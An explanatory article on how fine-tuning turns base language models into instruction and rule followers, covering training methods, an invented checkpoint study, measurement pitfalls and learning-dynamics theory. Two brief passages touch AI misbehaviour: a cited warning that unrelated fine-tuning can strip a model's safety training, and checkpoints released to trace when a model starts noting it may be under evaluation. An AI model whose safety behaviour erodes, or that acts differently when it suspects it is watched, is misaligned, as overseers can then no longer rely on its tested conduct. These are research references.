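# How fine-tuning turns a text predictor into a rule-follower, traced across training checkpoints

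## What changes when a text predictor learns to follow rules

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of documents to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. This produces a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any passage. To turn it into an assistant, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. After fine-tuning, the model carries out a request instead of continuing its text.

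Researchers know that this change happens but are much less sure how. One way to find out is to save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, during fine-tuning. Researchers can then give every checkpoint the same prompts to see when the new behaviour appears, and examine the network at each checkpoint to see what changed inside it.

### One prompt, three behaviours

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the example prompt "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". A base model may continue it with "Give me a recipe for cake", which is a sensible prediction because many ordinary documents are lists of requests. An instruction-tuned model instead writes something like "Tiramisu is made by" and goes on to give the recipe.

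Suppose every answer in the fine-tuning data ends with four hash marks and a number, as final answers do in one widely used set of school maths problems. If a model that has learned this rule is asked for a recipe, it gives the recipe and then writes "####6" underneath, whether or not a number makes sense there.

There are three behaviours to trace. The first is continuing text. The second is broad instruction following, which means answering many kinds of requests instead of extending them. The third is obeying a narrow rule, which is one specific requirement on responses, such as a fixed ending or a behaviour tied to one kind of prompt. Hewitt and colleagues describe broad instruction following as a spectrum of better and worse responses with no single boundary. A fixed ending is either present or absent, so a few lines of code can compute rule compliance, the share of responses to a stated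 set of prompts that satisfy the rule.

A model that follows instructions well may follow a narrow rule if the prompt states it, but not necessarily if the rule appears only as a pattern in the training examples. Thousands of different texts would be good tiramisu recipes, and hardly any of them end in hash marks. Learning to respond with a recipe rather than further requests does not teach the model to choose the few that do.

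A model trained on examples with hash marks after maths answers could learn to add them only to maths answers or to every answer. When Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned models on maths problems alone, the models kept the full maths style on prompts very like the training problems. On most other prompts they wrote ordinary answers, though many of these still ended with a stray "####1". Narrow training can therefore produce surprisingly broad instruction following. But a model they fine-tuned on chess games produced chess moves for almost any prompt and barely followed instructions. A curve of instruction following across checkpoints is therefore a poor guide to when a model learned a narrow rule.

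### How the training works

For any stretch of text, a language model outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a token given probability 0.5 and 4.6 for a token given probability 0.01, so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. To generate text, software picks a token from the model's distribution, appends it, and runs the model again.

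Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps this loss and changes the data. Given k pairs of an instruction and the response the model should give, it minimises

(1/k) · Σ −log p(responseᵢ | instructionᵢ)

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the instruction and the response tokens before it. So supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is still next-token prediction, but developers choose the texts and only the response tokens count towards the loss. Each response ends with a special end-of-sequence token, so the model also learns when to stop.

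Because the formula adds up the loss on every token, a model can learn a narrow rule with little change in its total loss. Suppose a response has 300 tokens with a loss of about 1 each, followed by a three-token ending required by the rule. The base model assigns the ending low probability, so its tokens have a loss of 4.6 each. The ending then contributes roughly 14 of the total loss of 314. Rule compliance could go from zero to complete while the total loss changed by less than five per cent, which ordinary noise might well hide.

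Instruction and response reach the model as one string, so a chat template uses fixed markers to show where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. In the format that Hewitt and colleagues used, one marker opens the user's turn and another opens the assistant's. A base model may never have seen such markers. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), four of the six base models could barely answer multiple-choice questions correctly inside their chat templates. A poor score at the first checkpoint, before fine-tuning, can therefore reflect an unfamiliar format as much as a missing ability.

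After SFT, many developers go on to preference optimisation. They collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which of the two is better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains on these pairs with the loss

−log σ(β · (a − b))

Here *a* is the log of the ratio between the preferred response's probability under the model in training and its probability under a frozen earlier copy, and *b* is the same quantity for the rejected response. The symbol σ denotes the logistic function, and β is a constant that sets the scale. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Comparing against the frozen copy discourages the model from drifting far from where it started.

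Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on responses it writes itself, without example answers. A program checks each response (for instance, whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests), and training makes the responses that pass more likely. A fixed ending suits this method because a program can easily check for it. But RLVR can only reward a passing response if the model already produces one now and then, whereas SFT can train the model on a response it would never have written.

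LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, determines which weights are trained, and developers can combine it with any of these objectives. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small addition to it, so that the layer uses W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and an inner width of 8, the addition has 65,536 trainable numbers against nearly 16.8 million in W, or about 0.4 per cent. Training fewer numbers reduces the computing resources an experiment needs. It also restricts the changes that fine-tuning can make, so a finding from a LoRA run may not carry over to a run that trains every weight.

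Some developers publish a checkpoint after each training stage. Gupta and colleagues used one such series, Tulu-3, which takes the base model Llama-3.1-8B through SFT on 939,000 examples, then DPO, then RLVR. Comparing these checkpoints shows which stage changed a behaviour, but not whether the change came in the first hundred steps of that stage or built up over all of it. To find that out, researchers need checkpoints saved within the stage.

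*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, relays the argument that studying only the final checkpoint risks misjudging what a structure in the model is for or where it came from. Internal changes can also come before the behaviour they support, and comparing the model only before and after training cannot reveal that order. Still, few studies follow one narrow rule from the first step of fine-tuning to the last with both behavioural and internal measurements. Much of the evidence on how models learn rules comes instead from pretraining, from comparisons of a base model with its finished version, or from models far smaller than the ones people use.

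### Where the question came from

Two proposals from early 2023 set out most of the questions. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda wrote *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a list for newcomers to reverse-engineering neural networks. He had published it by about 6 January, when the newsletter ML & AI Safety Updates (2023) reported it in its first issue of the year.

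In its part on training dynamics, Nanda asked whether anyone could find phase transitions in checkpoints from fine-tuning, meaning points at which a capability or an internal structure appears suddenly. By Nanda's own difficulty ratings this was a project of several weeks, perhaps two or three months. Related problems surrounded it:

- Does fine-tuning damage particular skills on the original kind of text, or make the model slightly worse at everything?
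- If researchers transplant activations (the network's intermediate values) between the old and new models on the same text, do a few components account for the difference, or do all of them contribute a little?
- Does the network overwrite old neurons, or squeeze new features in beside the old ones?

Nanda also guessed that fine-tuning mostly rewires existing circuits and strengthens or weakens them, and rarely builds new ones. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

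To get people started, Nanda supplied two small models, with one and four layers, that had been further trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, along with 163 checkpoints from that training. These are convenient for practice, but Wikipedia articles don't contain requests and replies, so a transition in those checkpoints would show how a model adapts to a new kind of text, not how it learns to follow instructions. In July 2024 Nanda added a note calling the list "fairly out of date", partly because it left out sparse autoencoders, a later tool for finding features in activations.

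The other proposal comes from *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model* (rpglover64, 2023), posted on the forum LessWrong on 10 February 2023. The post is about how instruction following develops out of token prediction in InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and then reinforcement learning on people's rankings of outputs. The proposal was to repeat that sort of fine-tuning while saving checkpoints, then give each checkpoint 100 or more new instructions and count how often it completes the text and how often it does as asked.

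The post included two other ideas. One was to take a prompt that gets some answer from the fine-tuned model and search for a different prompt that gets the same answer from the original model. The other was to fine-tune twice on the same data in different orders and find the checkpoint where the two runs diverge.

Another user, Jozdien, replied the same day that the premise was wrong. Jozdien argued that base GPT-3 can already follow instructions if the user wraps the request in a "Q:" and "A:" format, though after a few lines the model repeats itself and starts inventing new questions. Fine-tuning fixes those flaws and removes the need for the wrapper, but in Jozdien's view it adds no new capability. rpglover64 partly agreed but objected that the same input now gives very different output, even if the transformation behind the difference is simple.

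Jozdien and rpglover64 were partly addressing different questions. Jozdien was describing what the network can do given a well-chosen prompt, while rpglover64 cared about what it does with the prompt it gets. A demonstration on base GPT-3 supports Jozdien's point, but the proposed experiment is still as useful as before, because even an ability the base model already had must become the default at some step of fine-tuning.

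### Three accounts of what fine-tuning does

Jozdien holds a version of the elicitation account, which says that fine-tuning mainly reveals an ability the base model already had. Researchers usually call this account the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls a close relative of this view dominant and lists the usual evidence for it, including results in which about a thousand examples were enough and results in which fine-tuning changed mostly stylistic tokens.

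The forum post's search for a substitute prompt suggests a way to test the account. If the base model already has the ability, some prompt should draw the same answer from it without any change to its weights.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as already having an ability. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the hypothesis leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, so supporters and critics test different claims. Supporters cite cases where a little data, a few parameters or a slight prompt is enough to bring out an ability, while critics cite tasks on which performance keeps improving with much more training.

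Developers also increasingly put instruction data into pretraining, and a "base" model that has seen thousands of such examples would pass the prompt test because it had already been trained on instructions. Hewitt and colleagues therefore ran their experiments on an early OLMo model, whose developers had not intentionally included instruction data, as well as on the stronger Llama-2, for which there was no such assurance.

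The reweighting account generalises Nanda's guess. It holds that fine-tuning mainly strengthens, weakens or reconnects mechanisms that the base model already has. It goes beyond the elicitation account by making a claim about the network's internals. Gupta and colleagues give a recent statement of it in their study of why models abandon correct answers when a user hints at wrong ones. They conclude that later training seems to "change when and how strongly models use" a circuit that pretraining had already produced. If the account is right, the components behind a behaviour in the fine-tuned model should do the same job in the base model, though perhaps more weakly or only for differently formatted prompts.

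On the new-mechanism account, fine-tuning builds a mechanism that the base model lacked. If so, the search through the base model should not find one, even with a helpful prompt. A component or connection that produces the behaviour should appear at some later checkpoint, and disabling it should remove the behaviour.

The last two accounts have no sharp boundary between them, since reconnecting enough old parts eventually amounts to building a new mechanism. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) finds the circuit for a task at each checkpoint and counts how many of its components, and how many of the connections between them, have changed.

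*How Does Fine-Tuning Affect Your Model?* (Jain et al., 2023) proposes that fine-tuning typically adds a new "wrapper" on top of existing abilities, which stay in place underneath. If this is right, an ability that seems to have vanished should return within a few steps of further training on a task that needs it. The paper therefore warns that a developer who fine-tunes a model for an unrelated purpose may unintentionally remove its safety training.

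## How to measure rule-following at successive checkpoints

The three accounts disagree about what happens inside the network, but testing any of them starts with finding the training step at which the model began answering requests and the step at which it began obeying the rule. A hypothetical study shows how a researcher would find these steps and how easy it is to get them wrong.

### An invented study

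Suppose a researcher writes answers to 1,000 cookery questions and ends every answer with the same 20-token sentence: "Check the cooking times and temperatures against a second source before you serve this dish to your dinner guests." The researcher then trains a base model on these examples with SFT, using 20 examples per step. Each pass through the data takes 50 steps, so three passes take 150. Saving the model before training and after every fifth step gives 31 checkpoints.

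The intended rule is that answers about cooking end with the sentence and other answers don't. But every answer in the training data includes the sentence, so the model has no example of where the rule stops. The researcher should therefore write down the intended scope before training, to avoid deciding afterward that whatever the finished model does was the rule.

The researcher gives every checkpoint the same prompts and plots five curves:

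| Curve | Prompts | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Text continuation | 200 bare requests with no chat template | Outputs that extend the request or add further requests |
| Broad instruction following | 200 requests on subjects other than cooking | Outputs that a grader accepts as answers, ignoring the closing sentence |
| Compliance on trained prompts | 200 of the 1,000 training questions | Outputs that end with the exact sentence |
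| Compliance on new prompts where the rule applies | 200 cookery questions kept out of training | Outputs that end with the exact sentence |
| Compliance where the rule should not apply | The 200 requests on other subjects | Outputs that end with the exact sentence (the target is zero) |

Text continuation and instruction following need separate curves because some outputs are neither. A checkpoint partway through the shift from one to the other might repeat the question or end its output immediately. Tracking the loss on ordinary documents also helps, because a model may no longer continue requests by default but still predict text as well as before.

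If compliance rises on the trained questions but not on new cookery questions, the model has memorised particular answers. If it rises on cookery and other subjects together, the model has learned to end every answer this way. To teach the model to apply the rule only to cookery, the researcher would probably have to add training answers on other subjects that lack the sentence.

An early checkpoint that doesn't answer questions can hardly obey a rule about answers. Suppose a checkpoint answers 40 per cent of the cookery questions and ends 30 per cent of all its outputs with the required sentence, always after a real answer. Its compliance is 30 per cent overall but 75 per cent among its answers. Plotting both figures helps separate learning to answer from learning the rule. Response length can also distort measured compliance, because software may cut off a long answer before it reaches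 the required sentence.

### How pass/fail scoring creates a jump

Exact matching is the natural way to score the closing sentence, and it can make steady learning look sudden. Suppose the model's accuracy on each of the 20 tokens rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and then to 0.99. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of getting the whole sentence right is the per-token accuracy raised to the twentieth power:

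- 0.90²⁰ ≈ 0.12
- 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36
- 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Raising per-token accuracy by five percentage points raises the exact success rate by 24 points, and raising it by four more adds another 46. Over the same two steps, the expected number of wrong tokens falls from 2 to 1 to 0.2, which looks much less dramatic.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) disputes reports that large models suddenly gain "emergent abilities" that small models lack. The paper points out that loss per token tends to fall smoothly as models grow, so the probability p of a correct token, exp(−loss), rises smoothly too. A score that requires L correct tokens is roughly p to the power L, which makes the improvement look sudden. Counting wrong tokens, roughly L × (1 − p), shows gradual improvement from the same outputs.

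Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The share of fully correct answers seemed to jump at the larger model sizes, but the number of edits needed to correct each answer fell smoothly. With more test questions, small models that had seemed to fail completely scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92 per cent of the abilities that annotators had labelled emergent appeared under two scores, exact string match and an all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a suitable score.

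Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors aren't independent. The dependence is especially strong for a fixed sentence, since a model that has written "Check the cooking times and" will probably finish it. Whether the model writes the sentence depends almost entirely on the first token, where it either starts the sentence or ends the response.

Always picking the most likely token can also create an artificial jump in compliance. Suppose the only serious alternative to "Check" is the token that ends the response. When the probability of "Check" rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the sentence switches from absent to present on that prompt. If the software instead sampled tokens from the model's distribution, the same change would raise compliance from about 45 to 55 per cent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a test recording only whether a hidden score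 exceeds a threshold can jump from 0 to 1 while the score changes gradually. If most prompts cross the threshold within a few training steps of each other, compliance jumps across the whole prompt set.

The researcher should record the log-probability of the closing sentence alongside compliance, and list the first token's log-probability separately. It is best to measure both after an answer that stays the same at every checkpoint, because otherwise they will also reflect changes in the answers the model writes.

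### Jumps that survive a smoother score

A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), argues that performance on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation, still jumps sharply when researchers replace pass/fail scores with other measures. It also objects to the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the total rise in score by the size of a typical step between models. If four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the statistic is 8.5, which is below the cut-off for emergence even though the last model scores 70 points higher than the third.

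Those disputes concern models of different sizes, but evidence from checkpoints within training is more relevant here. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored pretraining checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams by accuracy, the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three measures showed the same tipping point once pretraining loss fell below a certain value. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary use, changed abruptly at the same time during training.

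*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) scored models trained to add numbers by the loss on their worst token instead of by exact match. A good score still requires every token to be right, but there is no pass/fail cut-off. The scores of models trained from different random seeds still fell into two clusters, so the cut-off alone could not explain why some runs succeeded and others failed.

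Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right that a jump in exact matching is weak evidence on its own, but not every jump seems to be an illusion. These later studies show that real jumps can happen in neural networks, but none of them fine-tuned a model on a narrow rule, so it's still unclear whether our closing sentence would appear in a jump. Even a jump in the log-probability doesn't establish that the mechanism behind it changed abruptly. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which many attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) changed gradually while their combined effect changed abruptly.

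For someone using the model, the sentence is either there or not, and exact compliance is still the right measure of that. The continuous score helps explain how that result came about.

### Checkpoint spacing, axes and sample size

Suppose compliance on new cookery questions goes from 2 per cent at step 30 to 96 per cent at step 40. A researcher who saved only every fiftieth step would see about zero at the start and nearly full compliance at step 50. A straight line between those measurements rises about two percentage points a step, but the true rate between steps 30 and 40 was more than nine. Even with a checkpoint every five steps, only one (step 35) would fall within the rise. If a behaviour appears and disappears between two checkpoints, the plot won't show it.

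A researcher can find where rule-following changes without saving every step of training by running the training twice. The first run shows roughly where the change happens, and the second repeats it with the same seed and data order, saving every step in that range, say from 25 to 45. This only works if the software reproduces the first run closely, which the researcher can check by comparing scores at the steps saved in both runs.

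The horizontal axis also affects how sudden a change looks. If compliance in a different run rises by the same amount at every step and reaches 100 per cent at step 150, the plot on an ordinary axis is a straight line. On a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 150, the first 10 percentage points of the rise take up more than half the width, so the same line looks like a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb. A logarithmic axis also makes early changes look more gradual. A change between steps 2 and 6 would take up about 22 per cent of it, compared with 3 per cent of an ordinary axis. A logarithmic axis is useful for looking at the first few steps, but a claim that a change is sudden should hold up on an ordinary one.

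Sampling error matters more than many plots suggest. If true compliance is 50 per cent, the standard error from 100 independent prompts is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or five percentage points. About 95 per cent of repeat measurements would then land between 40 and 60. The difference between two checkpoints tested on separate sets of 100 prompts has a standard error of about seven points. Giving both the same prompts usually reduces it, since questions that trip up one checkpoint tend to trip up the next. Cutting the error for a single checkpoint to one point takes 2,500 prompts.

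Small samples are especially misleading when the rule first appears. A checkpoint that writes the sentence 3 per cent of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of never writing it in 100 tries. The researcher would then record zero and date the rule's onset too late. Rewording the same questions doesn't fix this, because 100 versions of ten questions contain much less information than 100 different questions. With 31 checkpoints, one or two will probably fall outside their own 95 per cent range by chance, so a dip at a single checkpoint needs rechecking before anyone tries to explain it.

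### Templates, schedules, data order and seeds

In the invented study, the model learns the chat template and the closing sentence during the same steps, so compliance may rise partly because the model is getting used to the markers around the question. To check for this, the researcher can test each checkpoint with the template, with a plain question-and-answer layout, and with the bare question. If the closing sentence appears only with the template, the model may have learned to associate it with those markers more than with cooking.

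An unsuitable test format can also produce a smooth, believable curve that is wrong. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, followed social bias through more than 780 checkpoints from several model families. On a multiple-choice test of bias, early checkpoints often failed to give any valid answer, even when given five worked examples. Two sizes of OLMo 2 also tended strongly to choose particular answer letters, even after fine-tuning. The test spreads stereotyped answers about evenly over the letters, so a model that keeps choosing one letter gets a bias score near zero. The models did show bias when the researchers compared the probabilities of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, which a reader with only the multiple-choice curve might have missed.

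The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, is another source of false plateaus. Many runs raise it over the first few steps and then lower it steadily towards zero. With a straight-line decay, the first half of the run accounts for about three quarters of the summed learning rate. If compliance levels off after step 100, it may have reached its limit, or the updates may have become too small to change it. The checkpoint at step 75 also differs from the model that a 75-step run would have produced, because the shorter run would have finished its decay by then, so a researcher who wants to know what 75 steps can do has to run a 75-step schedule.

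Data order alone can cause a jump. If one topic dominates steps 30 to 35, the model may change there because of that topic. In our study, the second pass begins at step 51, when training starts to repeat questions. Compliance on trained prompts could diverge from compliance on new ones at that point even if nothing else about the learning changed. Shuffling the data differently in a second run shows whether a jump stays at the same step or moves with the examples. Barez and colleagues describe a more controlled version, the forked run, in which researchers start several continuations from one checkpoint and change a single factor, such as the data order or the seed.

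In fine-tuning, the random seed usually controls the order of the data and, with LoRA, the starting values of the added matrices. Yahia and colleagues compared ten pretraining runs of the same small model with different seeds. The overall score on one bias benchmark varied by 3.94 points, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44. That category has 72 sentence pairs, so 19.44 points is a difference of 14 pairs. Pretraining seeds also change the model's initial weights, so fine-tuning runs that share a base model may well differ less.

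It is best to plot each seed's run separately, because averaging can make sudden jumps look like gradual learning. If three runs jump at steps 25, 35 and 45, their average climbs over 20 steps.

### Choosing a checkpoint after seeing its scores

Striking scores are partly luck, but a researcher who has plotted the curves will naturally pick the checkpoints with those scores when choosing a few to examine internally. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured how much this matters.

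The analysis covered 75 SFT runs with 1,038 checkpoints in total. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families and had up to 14 billion parameters. Most runs used LoRA, and most configurations had three seeds. Each run trained on roughly 2,700 maths or commonsense examples for about 250 or 750 steps, with a checkpoint every 25 steps and at the end. In the median run, the best and worst checkpoints differed by 3.5 points of accuracy.

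Despite that spread, Chang and colleagues found that picking the most accurate checkpoint gave almost no advantage over the final one on unseen questions. They split the test questions in half, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half and scored it on the other, repeating this with 200 different splits. The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the questions used to pick it, but by only 0.05 points on the unseen questions, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.22 to +0.34.

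Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out examples gave a score 0.76 points below that of the final checkpoint. Choosing by loss also did worse when the researchers kept only every second, third or fourth checkpoint. Lower loss can therefore accompany worse behaviour late in a run, so researchers tracing a rule shouldn't use loss as a substitute for testing it.

More validation data improved checkpoint selection but did not establish that the selected checkpoint was better than the final one. On maths, going from 32 validation examples to a little over 300 raised the score of the checkpoint chosen by accuracy by 0.32 points on independent questions. Its lead over the final checkpoint was only 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.33 to +0.35. Chang and colleagues then trained 12 new runs on commonsense questions, having fixed the procedure in advance. Going from 32 to 1,024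 validation questions raised the score by 0.87 points, but again they could not establish a lead over the final checkpoint.

These runs used small datasets, and the tests measured task accuracy rather than rule-following. The first saved checkpoint came at step 25, so the results can't show how a behaviour begins. A rise in compliance from 2 to 96 per cent is too large to be explained by luck in choosing a checkpoint. Such luck is a greater risk for smaller claims, such as that compliance outside cookery peaks at step 65 or that one checkpoint follows instructions unusually well. The researcher can guard against this by using one set of prompts to choose the checkpoint and a fresh set to measure its behaviour.

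### Where researchers get checkpoints

Researchers who invent a rule have to fine-tune a model on it themselves, because no developer will have done so. Published checkpoints are more useful for studying broad instruction following, and until recently nearly all came from the ends of training stages. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) attributed slow progress in understanding the effects of fine-tuning partly to a shortage of published checkpoints, and named OLMo as a notable exception because its developers had published the model after each stage.

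Stage-by-stage checkpoint releases are now fairly common. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) used those for OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and 3.1, Tülu 2 and 3, and Zephyr. *Coopshift* (2026) also drew on SmolLM2, InternLM2, DeepSeekMath and Nemotron-Cascade. It compared one base, one SFT and one later release from each of seven model lines.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops the Olmo models, is the best-documented source of checkpoints from within a training stage. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT* announces step-numbered post-training checkpoints and gives step 1,375 as an example. Ai2's *olmo 3 post training* page lists intermediate checkpoints for its 7B RL-Zero models, which are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

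*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used five checkpoints from the RL-Zero model for code. Over 2,400 steps, the model's accuracy at recalling information from its prompt fell from 0.590 to 0.510 on the harder version of the task. A before-and-after comparison would have found the same fall, and five checkpoints are too few to show much about how accuracy changed in between.

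Volunteers and other organisations have filled some of the gaps by repeating Ai2's training. OpenEuroLLM's *OLMo-3-7B-Think-SFT Training Checkpoints* contains 20 checkpoints from a new 42,856-step run of the reasoning model's SFT stage. OpenEuroLLM compared the result with Ai2's official model to check that the reproduction had worked. The checkpoints are closer together early on, but the first comes at step 500, after around half a billion tokens. That gap is more than three times as long as our whole invented run.

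cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* covers the opening of the same stage for the larger model, with checkpoints at steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 and the data in the original order. Its makers wanted to trace when the model starts to mention that it may be under evaluation.

Anyone using these releases has to check where each run started. The run in *OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT Training Checkpoints* begins from the finished SFT reasoning model, so even its first checkpoint comes from a model that already follows instructions. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), even the base models were trained on some instruction data and reasoning traces, which Ai2 included to prepare them for the later stages.

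Problems with the checkpoint files can also distort the results. Yahia and colleagues found that the published OLMo 2 1B base model didn't match the last checkpoint of the run it was meant to come from. They suspect that this mismatch contributes to an apparent change in performance at the start of fine-tuning. They also excluded three early 13B checkpoints that performed like an untrained model, unlike the checkpoints on either side.

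Researchers usually train a smaller model and save their own checkpoints when the ones they need don't exist. Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein did this for *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) because they had only end-of-stage releases for OLMo 2 and Tülu 3. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the SFT and DPO data that Ai2 had used for OLMo 2 1B, kept the published Tülu 3 settings, and tested the model during training. They left out reinforcement learning because of its cost and assumed it would follow the trends they saw in DPO.

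## What theory says about how training on some prompts changes others

Every training example in the invented cookery study is about food, but training on them might also raise compliance on tax questions. A neural network uses the same weights to produce all its answers, so an update that makes one answer more likely usually changes others too. A short calculation gives the approximate size of the change.

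### One gradient step and two prompts

Let log p(train) be the log-probability of a training response given its prompt, and log p(test) the log-probability of some response to a different prompt. The gradient of either quantity, written ∇, is a list with one number per weight, which gives the rate at which the log-probability rises as that weight increases. Under the SFT loss, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights θ by

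Δθ = η · ∇log p(train)

When the weights change slightly, any smooth function of them changes by roughly its own gradient times Δθ. So

Δ log p(test) ≈ η · ⟨∇log p(test), ∇log p(train)⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive if moving the same weights in the same direction makes both responses more likely. Training on one response makes the other more likely when the inner product is positive and less likely when it is negative.

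A toy model has three weights and decides only whether to add the closing sentence. One weight is active for every request, one only for cooking requests and one only for tax requests. The model adds up the active weights and passes the total through the logistic function to get p, the probability of adding the sentence. With the shared weight at −2.2 and the others at zero, p is about 0.10 for both kinds of request.

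In this model, the gradient of log p is 1 − p for each active weight and zero for the rest, so it is (0.9, 0.9, 0) for a cookery question and (0.9, 0, 0.9) for a tax question. The inner product of the cookery gradient with itself is 1.62, and with the tax gradient it is 0.81. One step with η = 0.1 on a cookery answer that includes the sentence therefore raises the log-probability by about 0.16 on cookery and 0.08 on tax. The probabilities rise from 0.10 to about 0.117 and 0.108, respectively. The log-probability on tax rises half as much as on cookery, entirely through the shared weight, although the data contains no tax examples.

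### Three factors behind the change

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split this influence into three factors. For a response of one token, the formula is

Δ log π(x_o) ≈ −η · A(x_o) · K(x_o, x_u) · G(x_u, y_u)

Here x_u is the prompt used in the update, y_u is its correct token, and x_o is the prompt being observed. The left side lists the change in log-probability for every token in the vocabulary.

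G is the training signal, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities). In SFT, it equals the model's current probabilities minus a list that has 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. The signal shrinks as the model learns the example. The correct token's entry is −0.90 when its probability is 0.10, and −0.01 when its probability is 0.99.

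K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how similar the two prompts are for this network. It is a table of inner products between the gradients of their logits. Two questions that look unrelated to a reader can have a large K if the network processes them with the same weights.

A depends only on the current probabilities π for x_o. It equals I − 1πᵀ, so it subtracts the average logit change, weighted by these probabilities, from each token's logit change. Since probabilities must sum to one, a token becomes more likely only if its logit change exceeds that average.

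The toy model's figure for the tax question, 0.081, is likewise the product of four factors: the learning rate (0.1), the effect of the tax question's current probabilities (0.9), the one shared weight (1), and the training signal from the cookery answer (0.9).

For a longer response, the formula sums the influence of every token in the training response, and K also depends on the text of both responses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the formula to models that refuse harmless requests, simplifies the calculation by analysing only the first token. The same shortcut would suit the closing sentence, because the model's choice at that sentence's first token determines almost all of what follows.

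To extend the formula over many steps, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable during training. They checked this on a handwritten-digit classifier and on language models. In the classifier, training on images of 4 also raised the probability of 9, because the two digits look alike. The assumption is probably least reliable around a transition, because if fine-tuning builds a new mechanism, the gradients that K compares will change with it.

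Ren and Sutherland tested the account on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on 5,000 examples at a time and, every 25 updates, measured the log-probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts. The responses in the training data became more likely throughout. The log-probability of paraphrases the models had never seen rose slightly and then fell, while that of random strings of words fell from the start. They propose that learning a response makes similar text more likely and everything else less likely, and that the effect on similar text weakens as G shrinks.

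The probability of preferred answers to *other* training questions also kept rising. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this causes some hallucinations, because a model asked one question may give part of the answer to another. It may also explain why a fixed ending could spread so easily. If all 1,000 answers end with the same sentence, training on each one makes that sentence more likely.

### Why preference training can lower the preferred answer

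DPO's loss can improve while the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. Researchers had seen this repeatedly, and Ren and Sutherland explain it with what they call the squeezing effect.

Suppose tokens A, B, C and D have probabilities 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and training pushes down D's log-probability. One gradient step of size 1 on the logits lowers D's logit by 0.99 and raises each other logit by that token's probability, so A's logit rises by 0.80 and C's by only 0.04.

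| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.890 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.087 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.021 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 |

D had almost no probability to begin with, but pushing it down still made B and C lose nearly half of theirs, all of which went to A. If C was the start of a good answer, pushing down a bad one made that good answer less likely. Ren and Sutherland prove that, in logistic regression, pushing down a label always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other label. The effect is stronger when the distribution is already peaked and when the pushed-down label is already unlikely.

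Real DPO also raises the probability of the preferred response. In this simplified picture, the side effects of the two updates on other tokens cancel only until the responses diverge. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the combined effect is more complicated than the one-token case.

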